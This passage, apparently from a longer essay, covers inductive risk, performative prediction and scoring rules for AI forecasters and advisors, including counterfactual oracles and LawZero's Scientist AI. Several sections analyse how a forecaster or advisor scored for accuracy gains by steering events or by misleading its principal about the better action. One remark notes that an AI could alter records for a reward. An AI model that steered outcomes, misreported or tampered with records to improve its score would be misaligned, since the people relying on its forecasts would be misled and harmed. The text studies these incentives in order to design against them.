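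Douglas argues that a pathologist with a borderline slide has to consider which mistake would be worse, since a missed tumour could lead to weak regulation and a wrongly diagnosed one to needless expense. If the pathologists did not know each rat's dose, a general tendency to see too many tumours would affect all groups alike and largely cancel out. But an expert could recognise the rats on the two higher doses, because their livers had visible toxic damage.

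The same problem can arise in training data. Suppose that of 100 slides, 20 clearly show tumours, 60 clearly do not, and 20 are borderline, of which eight are really tumours. The true rate is 28%, but if a pathologist labels every borderline slide a tumour to be safe, the labelled rate is 40%. A predictor trained on these labels with plain log loss will learn to report 40% on average, and it will do better than an accurate predictor on any proper score calculated from the same labels. The objective is outcome-neutral, but the labels have inflated the probabilities, much as an outcome weight would. This inflation is harder to correct than an outcome weight, because nothing in the data distinguishes the borderline slides labelled as tumours from the clear cases.

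Developers can avoid much of this by keeping the individual judgements. If three of seven pathologists see a tumour, the developers can use 3/7 as the label, so nobody has to round a doubtful case up or down. The best report is then 43%. The votes still measure disagreement rather than truth, and all seven pathologists may be too cautious.

Values can also influence definitions. Whether some abnormal growths count as tumours is partly a matter of convention, and a health agency may reasonably prefer a broad definition because early growths matter to patients. Similarly, monsoon onset can be defined by the rain that farmers plant by. Such choices change the question, but a forecaster can still answer it honestly. A pathologist who calls a slide a tumour while thinking that it probably doesn't meet the chosen definition is misreporting their own judgment.

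Douglas also considers the choice between two models of how dioxin causes cancer. In one, doses below a certain level are harmless, while in the other the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. Countries that assumed a safe level allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not. The rat study could not show which model was right. Even if the lowest dose caused cancer in an extra 1% of rats, there was a 60% chance that none of the 50 rats in that group would develop an additional tumour. Larger studies are expensive, as even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

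A forecaster could average the two models, but the evidence leaves it very uncertain how much weight each deserves. Douglas's argument is most persuasive here, because any figure depends heavily on judgement. But if the forecaster favours the model with no safe dose because regulating too weakly would be worse than regulating too strictly, a regulator who then adds a safety margin will count the same concern twice. Publishing the risk under each model, along with the average and its weights, would let the regulator decide how cautious to be.

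Douglas limits the argument by holding that values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a hypothesis to be true is never a reason to believe it. The argument therefore does not support an outcome reward, which would give a predictor an incentive to favour whichever answer led to the preferred result.

### Coarse scales and hedged statements

Scientists who advise governments often have to express their beliefs on a fixed scale. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, argues that this translation can require a value judgement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. It also states its confidence in these likelihoods. In an example from Dethier (2023), the panel has high confidence that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming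 from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C.

Suppose a flood agency can publish only 5%, 20% or 50%, and its forecaster believes the chance of a flood is 12%. Reporting 5% gives the lowest expected Brier loss, while reporting 20% gives the lowest expected log loss. Strictly proper scores can disagree when the forecaster cannot state the exact probability, because the scores weight users' cost ratios differently. The farmer, whose cost ratio is 10%, should move the herd but will do so only if the report is 20% or higher. A neighbour with a cost ratio of 15% should do nothing, but will act unless the report is 5%. Whichever figure the forecaster picks, one of them will make the wrong decision. Steele's argument thus justifies a threshold weight, which the forecaster can hardly avoid here.

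The adviser can also easily remove the difficulty by publishing 12%. A human expert may have only a vague belief that the chance is "around 10%", but a computer model calculates a number anyway, and the adviser can print it without extra work. Steele's second argument repairs Rudner's reply to the probability view by distinguishing private from public decisions. People deciding for themselves can act on a hunch without putting it into words, whereas an adviser must make a statement on which others will rely. Advisers also help determine which policies and outcomes a government considers. These are real value judgements about which questions to answer and how to present the answers, but they do not require the adviser to change 12% to 20%.

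Betz thinks that advisers can avoid the problem even when they have no precise probability. As Betz reconstructs it, the argument from inductive risk assumes that advisers must accept or reject unqualified statements, such as "dioxin has a safe dose". They can instead give a range, report results under several models, or state what follows if certain assumptions hold. Douglas argued in a 2009 book that a statement of uncertainty can also be wrong, so someone still has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz answers that advisers can keep weakening a statement until it is as secure as "coal burns" or "plutonium is toxic", which policymakers take for granted. The IPCC gives its authors similar guidance. Those who cannot justify a probability give a range, and those who cannot justify a range give an order of magnitude or just the direction of change.

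This shows that advisers can always say something honest, but not that it will be useful. Suppose the flood agency can say with near certainty only that the chance of a flood is between 2% and 30%. The factory manager can safely keep the factory running, because even 30% is below the factory's cost ratio of 40%, but the shopkeeper and the farmer still don't know what to do. A best estimate of 12% would help them but is more likely to be wrong. Choosing between the range and the estimate means deciding whose needs matter more. An AI forecaster can easily publish both, so it rarely has to choose.

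Betz wants value-free advice mainly for the political reason that elected institutions, not a handful of experts, should set collective goals in a democracy. *Du Bois' democratic defence of the value free ideal* (2017) attributes a related defence to the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who held that value-free science retains public trust and lets its findings be used by the people best placed to use them. These arguments are especially strong when one model serves many people, as with the Indian monsoon forecasts.

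### Values inside a trained predictor

The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that values can influence a calculated probability in ways that nobody can trace. Climate scientists derive probabilities from collections of simulation models, which modellers have built up over decades. The modellers often chose what to add, and how, based on which predictions mattered more to society, such as those about drought. Scientists can't correct for these choices because nobody can work out how each one affected today's probabilities.

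In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker accepts that social values have some influence but thinks Winsberg exaggerates it. For example, modellers may add a process simply because they already have the computer code for it. Parker also clarifies that defenders of Jeffrey's position can accept that values affect what evidence scientists have, as long as values do not affect how scientists judge its bearing on a hypothesis.

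In simple cases, scientists can keep their values separate from their forecasts. Suppose doctors fear missing a disease, so they choose a test that detects 95% of cases but also gives a positive result for 20% of healthy people. If a patient had a 10% chance of having the disease before the test, a positive result raises it to 35%. The doctors' values determined which test they used but not what the result means.

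This correction requires known error rates. Developers of weather and medical models can measure them on thousands of past cases without knowing the history of every design choice. No one can do this for forecasts of global temperatures in 2100 or of a kind of disaster that has never happened. Winsberg's objection is therefore more serious for such forecasts, where poor calibration could go unnoticed for decades.

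Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues more broadly that values enter machine learning through design choices, as well as through the data and the decisions people make with the output. Developers must make these design choices because many different rules can fit the same data. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, finds some arguments of this kind too hasty, because designers often have epistemic reasons for their choices, but agrees that other values inevitably enter when designers put those reasons into practice. For instance, a developer may prefer simpler rules because they predict new cases better, but must still decide how much additional accuracy would justify a longer training run. That decision is similar to choosing how much weight to give a question in an evaluation, and it does not justify biasing the answers.

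*The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) challenges the idea that each person has a single true probability for a model to discover. A model's categories determine which people it treats as equivalent. A 50-year-old might have a 5% risk of heart disease when grouped with others of the same age, and 12% when grouped with people of the same age and postcode. Both figures can be calibrated, and proper scores can't determine whether an insurer should use postcodes at all. "The honest probability" therefore always depends on what information is used, and people have to decide what to include.

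Researchers also face inductive risk when they draw conclusions from a model's score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a competition to predict people's life outcomes, whose scores suggested that these outcomes are only weakly predictable. If that conclusion is wrong, governments may miss opportunities to make policies more effective. If researchers instead wrongly concluded that the outcomes are highly predictable, governments might waste money on algorithms and harm the people they meant to help. These risks are good reasons to choose carefully how much evidence to require before using a predictor, but not to alter its probabilities.

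### LawZero's concession

LawZero does not defend the value-free ideal for human scientists. Fornasiere and colleagues write that human interests rightly shape science, and call this partiality "not a defect but a condition of responsibility". They propose a disinterested machine because they are not yet sure AI can handle such responsibility. Their case for Scientist AI is about safety, so showing that human scientists need values would not refute it.

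Douglas also argues that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for considering the foreseeable harm their mistakes could cause. It is unclear whether an AI predictor can be responsible in this sense, but its developers can. LawZero's developers will have to decide which records count as facts, which prior to use and what counts as harm. Their predictor will reflect those decisions even if it follows the evidence faithfully.

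Rudner thought scientists could become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make. Menon and Stegenga (2023) argue that scientists should act as if science should be value-free, even if they can never fully achieve that ideal. Developers can follow both recommendations by training a predictor to report what the evidence supports, while publishing the definitions, labelling rules and modelling choices behind it. People who disagree with a choice can then try a different one and see how much the forecast changes. The EPA and the paper industry were able to challenge Dow's tumour counts because the original slides still existed.

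## When a prediction changes what it predicts

Announcing a forecast can change the probability of the event it describes, which computer scientists call performative prediction. A newspaper report of a high chance of a bank run may lead depositors to withdraw their money, and a flood warning may lead the council to clear the drains. A pathologist's reading of a slide, by contrast, does not alter the number of tumours on it. The proofs that proper scores reward honesty assume that announcing a forecast does not affect the outcome. A forecaster whom people believe may be able to make a forecast come true just by publishing it, whereas LawZero's footballer had to throw a match to do so.

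### Why rewarding accuracy rewards steering

Suppose that announcing a probability q makes the event's probability 0.3 + 0.5q. A forecast of 60% is then self-consistent, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and no other forecast is. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected Brier loss will nevertheless announce something else. With p as the event's probability, the expected loss is p(1 − 2q) + q², and putting in p = 0.3 + 0.5q gives

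(0.3 + 0.5q)(1 − 2q) + q² = 0.3 − 0.1q.

The loss falls steadily as q rises, so announcing 100% minimizes it, even though the event then has only an 80% probability. Splitting the loss into its two parts shows why.

| Announced | Resulting probability | Loss from inaccuracy, (q − p)² | Loss from unpredictability, p(1 − p) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
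| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

In the usual proof that the Brier score is proper, the forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), so only the inaccuracy matters. Here the announcement changes both terms, and the forecaster accepts some inaccuracy to make the event more predictable.

Every strictly proper score creates an incentive of this kind. Suppose a forecaster keeps reporting 60% while the true probability moves away from 60%. The expected loss is an average of two fixed losses, weighted by the true probability, so it changes linearly with that probability. In at least one direction it falls or stays level, and reporting the new probability would give a lower expected loss than continuing to report 60%. The same argument applies to any starting probability between 0 and 1, so an honest forecaster expects a better score if the event becomes more likely,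 if it becomes less likely, or in both cases.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. Publishing q makes the probability of a run

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The first and last have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, though one leaves the bank probably safe and the other probably ruins it. None of the three is the best report. Announcing a certain run makes a run 94.6% likely, for an expected loss of 0.054, and no other announcement does as well.

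### How far the best report strays from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such examples are the normal case. If the influence of forecasts on the event is a smooth function drawn at random from a distribution that meets some mild conditions, then with probability one no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and optimal. Slightly exaggerating a self-consistent forecast barely reduces its accuracy, because the square of a small error is tiny, but it changes the predictability of the event in direct proportion to the exaggeration.

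The size of the distortion depends on how much influence the forecast has. If announcing q makes the event's probability a + bq, with b below a half, setting the derivative of the expected Brier loss to zero gives

q − p = b(q − ½),

unless the best report is 0 or 1. Suppose the influence in the first example is weaker, so that the probability becomes 0.48 + 0.2q. The self-consistent forecast is still 60%, but the best report is now 63.3%, and the event then has a probability of 60.7%. The exaggeration improves the expected loss by less than 0.001.

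Oesterheld and colleagues give a general bound on the forecast's error. Let L be the most that the event's probability can change per unit change in the forecast. For a yes-or-no event under Brier loss, the best report q differs from the resulting probability by at most L|q − ½|, and so by at most L/2. With L = 0.1, the error is at most five percentage points under Brier loss and at most about two under log loss, which penalizes near-certain forecasts very heavily when they are wrong. In the first example, where L is 0.5, the best report under log loss is 82% and the event then has a probability of 71%. That 11-point error is almost exactly the largest the bound allows.

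A forecast can have a small error and still steer the outcome substantially. When L is close to 1, the best report can be near zero even though the only self-consistent forecast is near one. That report would be nearly accurate because it would have brought about the outcome it described.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that an exponential score can make the distortion arbitrarily small, but it penalises errors very unevenly. To keep the error within one percentage point when L is 0.5, a misreport near 67% must be penalised about 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%. A network trained on such a score would probably learn little about probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score with a guarantee this tight has the same defect, and that with three or more outcomes no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. The exponential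 score also still favours one extreme among self-consistent forecasts, so in the bank example it could favour 90%.

They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated patterns of influence, of which 948 finished running. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of cases it exceeded 0.138. Large errors can therefore occur without a contrived example, but these figures are weak evidence of how often real forecasts would go wrong, because nobody knows how closely random patterns resemble a stock market or an electorate.

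Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asks whether audits would help. In one model, the event's probability drifts towards the forecast, as in the first example above, and an auditor penalises the forecaster more the further the forecast is from the original probability p. Under Brier loss, an expected penalty of 0.5(q − 0.6)² lowers the best report in the first example from 100% to 70%, and a penalty ten times as large lowers it to 61%. Chan proves that no finite penalty lowers the best report to 60%, whichever strictly proper score the user chooses.

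Chan's alternative is to pay the forecaster the same amount whatever happens, minus the audit penalty. The forecaster then gains nothing from a predictable world and does best by reporting p. For a human expert, this would be a salary with a fine for misreporting. But it requires an auditor who can tell roughly what p was, and such an auditor may not need the forecaster. Chan also points out that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm.

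The "honest" report in Chan's model is the probability before the announcement, which the announcement may change. Chan's second model describes an election in which supporters of a clear favourite stay at home. If the favourite had a 90% chance of winning, announcing 90% would lower it to 64%. A newspaper that announced 90% would report its evidence faithfully but still badly misinform its readers about the result.

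### Threshold weights can reverse the steering

A threshold weight keeps honesty optimal while forecasts have no influence, but it changes which way an influential forecaster wants to push. Take a score that measures only the regret of the farmer by the river, whose cost ratio is 0.1. Below 10% the farmer leaves the herd where it is, with an expected regret of 0.9p. Above 10% the farmer moves it, and regrets this if no flood comes, with an expected regret of 0.1(1 − p). An honest forecaster's expected loss is therefore

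min(0.1(1 − p), 0.9p).

This is highest at p = 0.1. Above 10%, the forecaster's score improves as the flood becomes more likely, because a flood makes the farmer's precaution the right decision. The turning point under Brier loss is 50%. So if the chance of a flood is 30%, the forecaster would improve the Brier score by lowering that chance to 20%, but would improve the farmer's score by raising it to 40%. The bounded Brier score for cost ratios from 5% to 20% has its turning point at about 18%.

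The difference can be dangerous. Suppose the town has a 50% chance of flooding if nobody warns it, and the council clears more drains the higher the forecast, so that announcing q makes the chance 0.5 − 0.5q. The self-consistent forecast is 33%. Under Brier loss the best report is 37.5%, which lowers the chance to 31% and so slightly overstates it. Under the farmer's score the best report is 10%. That is just high enough for the farmer to move the herd, but the council clears few drains in response, so the chance of a flood only falls to 45%. The factory manager should halt production at anything above 40%, but sees the 10% forecast and keeps the factory running.

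This perverse incentive arises because regret leaves out the cost of moving the herd when there is a flood. If the evaluator scored the forecaster on the farmer's whole cost, the expected loss from an honest forecast would be min(0.1, p), and the forecaster would never gain from a flood becoming more likely. The two scores differ only by a term that depends on the outcome, and once forecasts can affect events, that term acts as a reward for particular outcomes.

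An evaluator could add such a term on purpose, as in the earlier floodgate example. In the first example above, a penalty of 1 for each event makes the expected loss 0.6 + 0.4q. The best announcement is then 0%, which lowers the event's probability to 30% but tells people that the event cannot happen.

### Beliefs that change the facts

Philosophers who judge degrees of belief by their accuracy have met the same problem. In 2013, Hilary Greaves described cases in which a belief changes the facts it concerns. In one, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Any degree of confidence therefore matches his actual chance, but expected Brier loss is lowest when he is certain he will succeed or certain he will fail. In another, Alice's insecure boss will promote her with probability 1 − x, where x is her confidence that he will. Only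 50% confidence matches the resulting chance of promotion, and it also has the lowest expected Brier loss.

Greaves's most troubling case involves Emily, who can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten comes out with a probability of one half. If she is certain that there is no child, all ten come out. If she believes her eyes, the best she can do is assign a probability of 50% to each of the ten coming out, which gives a total expected Brier loss of 2.5. If she denies what she sees, she incurs a loss of 1 for that belief but can predict the other ten perfectly, so her total loss is only 1. A theory that tells her to maximise her expected accuracy therefore seems to recommend believing something obviously false.

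In 2019 Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein replied that this confuses a state of belief with the act of adopting it. Their argument relies on direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas actions are supposed to make the world fit what someone wants. We should therefore judge Emily's beliefs by how well they fit the world as it is, without giving them credit for making the world easier to describe. If we hold the ten children's chances fixed at one half, switching to the belief that there is no child in front of her only makes her less accurate.

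This reply gives the right verdict on Emily and explains what goes wrong with the influential forecaster, whose ordinary training score depends partly on how announcing a forecast changes the outcome. A forecast passes Konek and Levinstein's test if no other forecast would score better against the probabilities that this one produces, a condition close to what computer scientists call performative stability. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a strictly proper score, exactly the self-consistent forecasts pass. The test does not help Bob choose, since every degree of confidence passes it. A neural network will also learn whatever its training rewards, regardless of any norm for belief, so developers have to build the test into the training.

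### Taking the incentive away

One way to build it in is to hold the outcome probabilities fixed at each step while adjusting the forecast to match them, and then let the world respond. In the first example, starting from 50%, the forecast moves to 55%, then 57.5%, and approaches 60%. The update never rewards the forecaster for how its forecast alters the event. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss several training methods of this kind and show that they lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the starting point determines which one the forecaster reaches. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. The depositors' savings therefore depend on an arbitrary initialisation, even though the forecaster was never rewarded for a bank run.

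Another approach is to change what the score measures. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) propose grading forecasts by an unbiased estimate of their distance from the probabilities they bring about. For Brier loss, this means keeping (q − p)², where q is the forecast and p is the resulting probability, and discarding p(1 − p), the part that rewards steering. All self-consistent forecasts then have an expected score of zero, so the forecaster is indifferent between them. Since p can't be observed, (q − p)² has to be estimated from outcomes. Given two independent outcomes y and y′ under the same forecast, the product (q − y)(q − y′) is an unbiased estimate. An online shop that shows one forecast to thousands of separate customers could collect such pairs, but an election forecaster could not,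 because each election happens only once.

The best-known remedy removes the audience. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which works as follows:

1. The oracle writes an answer, and a random device occasionally triggers an "erasure".
2. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score.
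3. If there is no erasure, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

The oracle can be rewarded only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best answer is the probability of the event given that the answer is erased.

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for read ones. If a company would otherwise have made 6 and people read a prediction of 6, it made 7.8. The self-consistent prediction, which would have matched the profit even after people read it, was 10.5.

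For the town by the river, a counterfactual oracle would announce a 50% chance of a flood, which is the chance if nobody warns the council. The council would then clear the drains and reduce the chance to 25%. The forecast is useful to the council because it needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of risks should be self-defeating in this way. The factory manager, however, would read the 50% forecast and halt production, even though the actual chance would be well below the 40% that justifies halting.

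The design has other drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if the operators erase one answer in a hundred, they need a hundred questions for each training example. They must also be willing to discard an answer unread, even if it is a flood warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's internal model, which avoids this but relies on the model being right. An automatic system has to be able to check the answer, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody will test it even after an erasure. After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

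Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. This limits what it could say to manipulate them, but even a one-word answer to "Which share will rise?" can be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore advise asking such an oracle questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

Developers could apply that advice to training too, by using only events that the forecast could not have affected. Past events qualify, and training on a fixed set of them is part of what consequence invariance requires. Some near-future events almost qualify. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid-19 project that kept to short horizons, over which new public health measures would have little effect on the numbers. But this restriction excludes many events that people most want to forecast because there is still time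 to change them, such as next winter's epidemic. A predictor trained this way is also not trained to anticipate how people respond to its forecasts, and its developers still have to decide what it should forecast when people will respond.

### Asking "if you were to output q"

In LawZero's proposal, Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to answer questions of the form "if you were to output q, how likely would the event be?" Each question fixes q in advance, so the predictor doesn't choose what to announce, and each value of q has one right answer. In the first example, it should answer 0.30 for q = 0, 0.55 for q = 0.5 and 0.80 for q = 1. Training must not send any signal back through the published figure. Developers could give the predictor relevant evidence by setting up small artificial cases in which a published prediction affects the result, and adding the outcomes to the dataset.

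The scaffold then searches for a value of q that the predictor would still output if q were published. In the first example, that value is 0.6. If there are several, the scaffold chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted chance of harm, which would lead it to publish 10% for the bank. If there are none, it can publish the forecast with the smallest gap between q and the predictor's answer.

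This is better than leaving the choice to a score or to the starting point of training, because people can see the criterion and object to it. But somebody still chooses an outcome. In Bengio and colleagues' example of the moving point, every forecast from a quarter to three quarters is self-consistent, so whoever writes the criterion largely decides where the point goes. A depositor who reads "10%" also cannot tell that "90%" would have been equally accurate, unless the scaffold's output includes that fact. And the method needs good answers for values of q that nobody has published, where data are scarcest.

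The fallback rule can lead to serious harm. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of many cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast of 50% or less leads to an outbreak, and any higher forecast prevents one, so no forecast is correct. A forecast of exactly 50% comes closest to the result, but it lets the outbreak happen. A forecast of 51% would prevent the outbreak and be only one point further from the result. The scaffold would therefore need to take harm into account here too, or avoid publishing a single number.

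If the event's probability changes smoothly with the forecast, a self-consistent forecast always exists. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that even without that assumption, prediction can be accurate by a standard called outcome indistinguishability, which requires that a chosen set of statistical tests cannot distinguish predicted outcomes from real ones. In the epidemic, a forecaster could pick 49.9% or 50.1% at random each time. Outbreaks would follow half of these forecasts, so the forecasts would pass a calibration test that treated the two figures as the same. Perdomo adds that such predictions are often undesirable. A health ministry would learn nothing from these forecasts, and half the time there would be an outbreak that a firmer warning could have prevented.

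Boeken and colleagues recommend forecasting the event separately for each possible response, which is more informative. In the epidemic example, the forecaster would say that there will certainly be many cases without distancing and few with it. Both statements are true whatever the policymakers do. More generally, if the forecast affects the event only through some response, and nothing else influences both the response and the event, the probabilities given each response do not depend on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when only the pattern of causes is known, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if this kind of separation holds. But ordinary proper scores again fail to guarantee that the forecaster will report it, because the forecasts still help determine which response people choose. As a remedy for forecasts that select an action, *Joint Scoring Rules*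 (2024) proposes making several predictors compete for a fixed total score.

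## When the advice decides which action is taken

An advisor can give people what they need to choose between actions by forecasting the result of each one separately. But people take only one action and see only its result, so when the advisor's forecasts determine their choice, the advisor also determines which forecast is tested.

Suppose action A succeeds with probability 50% and action B with probability 5%. The advisor knows this, and the principal (the person who has to decide) takes whichever action has the higher forecast. If the advisor reports honestly, the principal takes A, and the advisor's expected Brier loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the advisor says A has no chance and gives B its true 5%, the principal takes B, and the expected loss is only 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The advisor therefore lowers its expected loss by making the principal ten times less likely to succeed, and the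 lie goes undetected because the principal never tries A.

In an example from Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules*, certain patients in intensive care have a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would cut to 20%. The outcome is easier to predict without the extra care (an expected loss of 0.09 against 0.16), so the advisor scores best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The advisor has this incentive whenever a worse action is more predictable than the best one. But if action A succeeded 90% of the time and action B 60%, the advisor and the principal would both prefer A.

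Decision markets, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson in 1999, have a similar problem. The principal opens a prediction market for each action, takes the action with the best forecast and cancels all bets on the others. Traders revise the forecasts in turn, and each earns the amount by which the revision improves the score. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a 67% chance of profit for solar and 40% for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 33%.

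If this trader corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and cancels the solar bets. The trader earns nothing, because the wind forecast was already right. The trader can get the company to invest in solar by also claiming that wind has no chance, and can then expect to gain 2/9 of a point. So a trader in a decision market gains by steering the company towards whichever action the market has misjudged most.

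### Why no neutral score works for a single advisor

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the principal always takes the best-looking action, no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can ensure that a single advisor scores best by forecasting honestly. Their example uses log loss and two actions with success rates of 50% and 25%. By steering the principal to the worse action, the advisor cuts its expected loss from 0.69 to 0.56.

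Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, success and failure. Let G(p) be the expected score, with higher being better, for an honest forecast of an action that succeeds with probability p. Strict propriety makes G strictly convex, and symmetry makes G(p) equal to G(1 − p). G is therefore lowest at p = ½, so an action with an even chance of success gives the advisor the lowest expected score, however good the action is for the principal.

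It is also difficult to get advisors to report honestly about the rejected actions. Chen and colleagues point out that if two advisors disagree only about an action that the principal will certainly not take, any given report earns both of them the same expected score. The same report is therefore best for both, although it cannot be honest for both.

### Taking every action some of the time

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, restore the incentive by making every action possible. The principal chooses at random, giving each action some probability, and divides the score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the principal takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. An honest advisor's expected loss is

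0.9 × (0.25/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475/0.1) = 0.2975.

The probabilities cancel, so the advisor gains nothing by changing them. Calling A hopeless raises the expected loss on A to 0.5 and the total to 0.5475. Randomising without the division would still reward lying, because the liar's expected loss would be 0.093 and the honest advisor's 0.230.

Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the others unless the assistant makes those worth proportionately more points.

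The method keeps the score neutral between outcomes but requires the principal to take bad actions on purpose. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 of the intensive-care patients described above, knows that extra care helps, and withholds it from a few to keep its advisor honest. The table assumes that the advisor normally pays £100 per point of Brier loss.

| Chance of withholding care | Expected extra deaths | Largest penalty for one forecast |
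|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | £1,000 |
| 1% | 7 | £10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.7 | £100,000 |

Making the bad action rarer saves lives but raises the payments in proportion. Chen and colleagues prove that the market's worst-case loss has no limit if the probability of any action can approach zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that moves the financial risk to a third party, but the risk to the patients remains. In neural network training, the scaled-up payments become rare examples with very large weights, and Hudson notes that the amount of data needed grows without limit as the probabilities shrink.

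The principal also has to keep the promise to randomise. A manager who has just learned which software developer is faster will not want to hire the slower one because of a dice roll, and Chen and colleagues call such behaviour "simply not credible". In a later paper, they relax the requirement slightly by letting the principal read the forecasts before setting the probabilities, as long as the advisors believe that every action remains possible. Leaving every action possible may be acceptable for an online shop choosing between two page layouts, where a bad choice loses a few sales, but it is unacceptable where the worst action could be catastrophic.

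### Giving the advisor a share in the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an advisor who recommends an action and forecasts its result, and a principal who always follows the recommendation. They show that a payment makes honesty optimal only if it amounts to giving or selling the advisor shares in the principal's project, where each share pays, for example, £1 per unit of the principal's utility.

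Suppose a share pays £1 if the action succeeds, and its price rises steadily from zero, reaching £1 by the time the advisor has bought one whole share. The advisor can buy any fraction q of it, for a total of q²/2. With y equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the advisor receives

qy − q²/2.

If the recommended action succeeds with probability p, the expected payment is highest at q = p, where it is p²/2. The advisor therefore expects 0.125 from recommending A and only 0.00125 from recommending B. It recommends A and buys half a share, from which the principal can infer that A has a 50% chance of success.

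This payment is closely related to the Brier score. Because y is either 0 or 1, it can be rewritten as

½ [y − (q − y)²],

which is half of a bonus of 1 for success minus the Brier loss. A smaller bonus might not work. With a bonus of 0.2, the advisor would expect −0.15 from recommending A and −0.0375 from recommending B, and so would still recommend B. The bonus has to exceed 0.45 to reverse this choice, and has to be at least 1 to work for every pair of actions.

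The bonus for success is an outcome reward, which an outcome-neutral objective rules out. In the earlier floodgate example, an outcome reward led a forecaster to exaggerate, because an alarming forecast was the only way to get the town to close the gate. An advisor who can recommend closing the gate has no need to exaggerate and can honestly forecast the 5% chance of a flood that remains with the gate closed. The same reward that can distort a forecast can therefore still lead to a good recommendation.

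Paying for accuracy alone would not make this advisor neutral either, since it creates a stake in predictability. A stake in success at least matches the principal's interests, as far as the principal can measure them. But if a hospital measured success by whether patients were alive at discharge, an advisor with a share could gain by recommending early discharge. An AI that could do more than recommend might find it easier to alter the records than to help the patients. Hudson objects that people often cannot specify their utility, and that an outcome may change what they value or their ability to report it. The principal could rate the result afterwards instead of defining success in advance, but the advisor would then gain by influencing the rating. (Developers who reward AI assistants for their users' results face the same difficulty.)

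Paying the advisor a share of the benefit also elicits less information than a full forecast would provide. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such payments can strictly reward the advisor for honestly reporting only two things, the recommended action and its expected utility. Suppose a water company wants to know the chance that a proposed dam will collapse. An advisor who believes the chance is 1 in 100 could report 1 in 10,000, adjust the other probabilities to keep the expected utility the same, and lose nothing. Paying extra for an accurate estimate of the collapse risk would give the advisor a reason to recommend whichever dam's future was easiest to predict.

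The principal must not let any of several advisors profit from the project's failure, so none of them can bet against it as a trader might bet against a company's shares. The principal also cannot pay advisors for how much they improve the final forecast, the way prediction markets do. Paying a fixed share of the result has some theoretical support as a practical compromise. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) shows that such linear contracts minimise the principal's worst-case regret under two assumptions about the information available to the experts.

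### Making advisors compete

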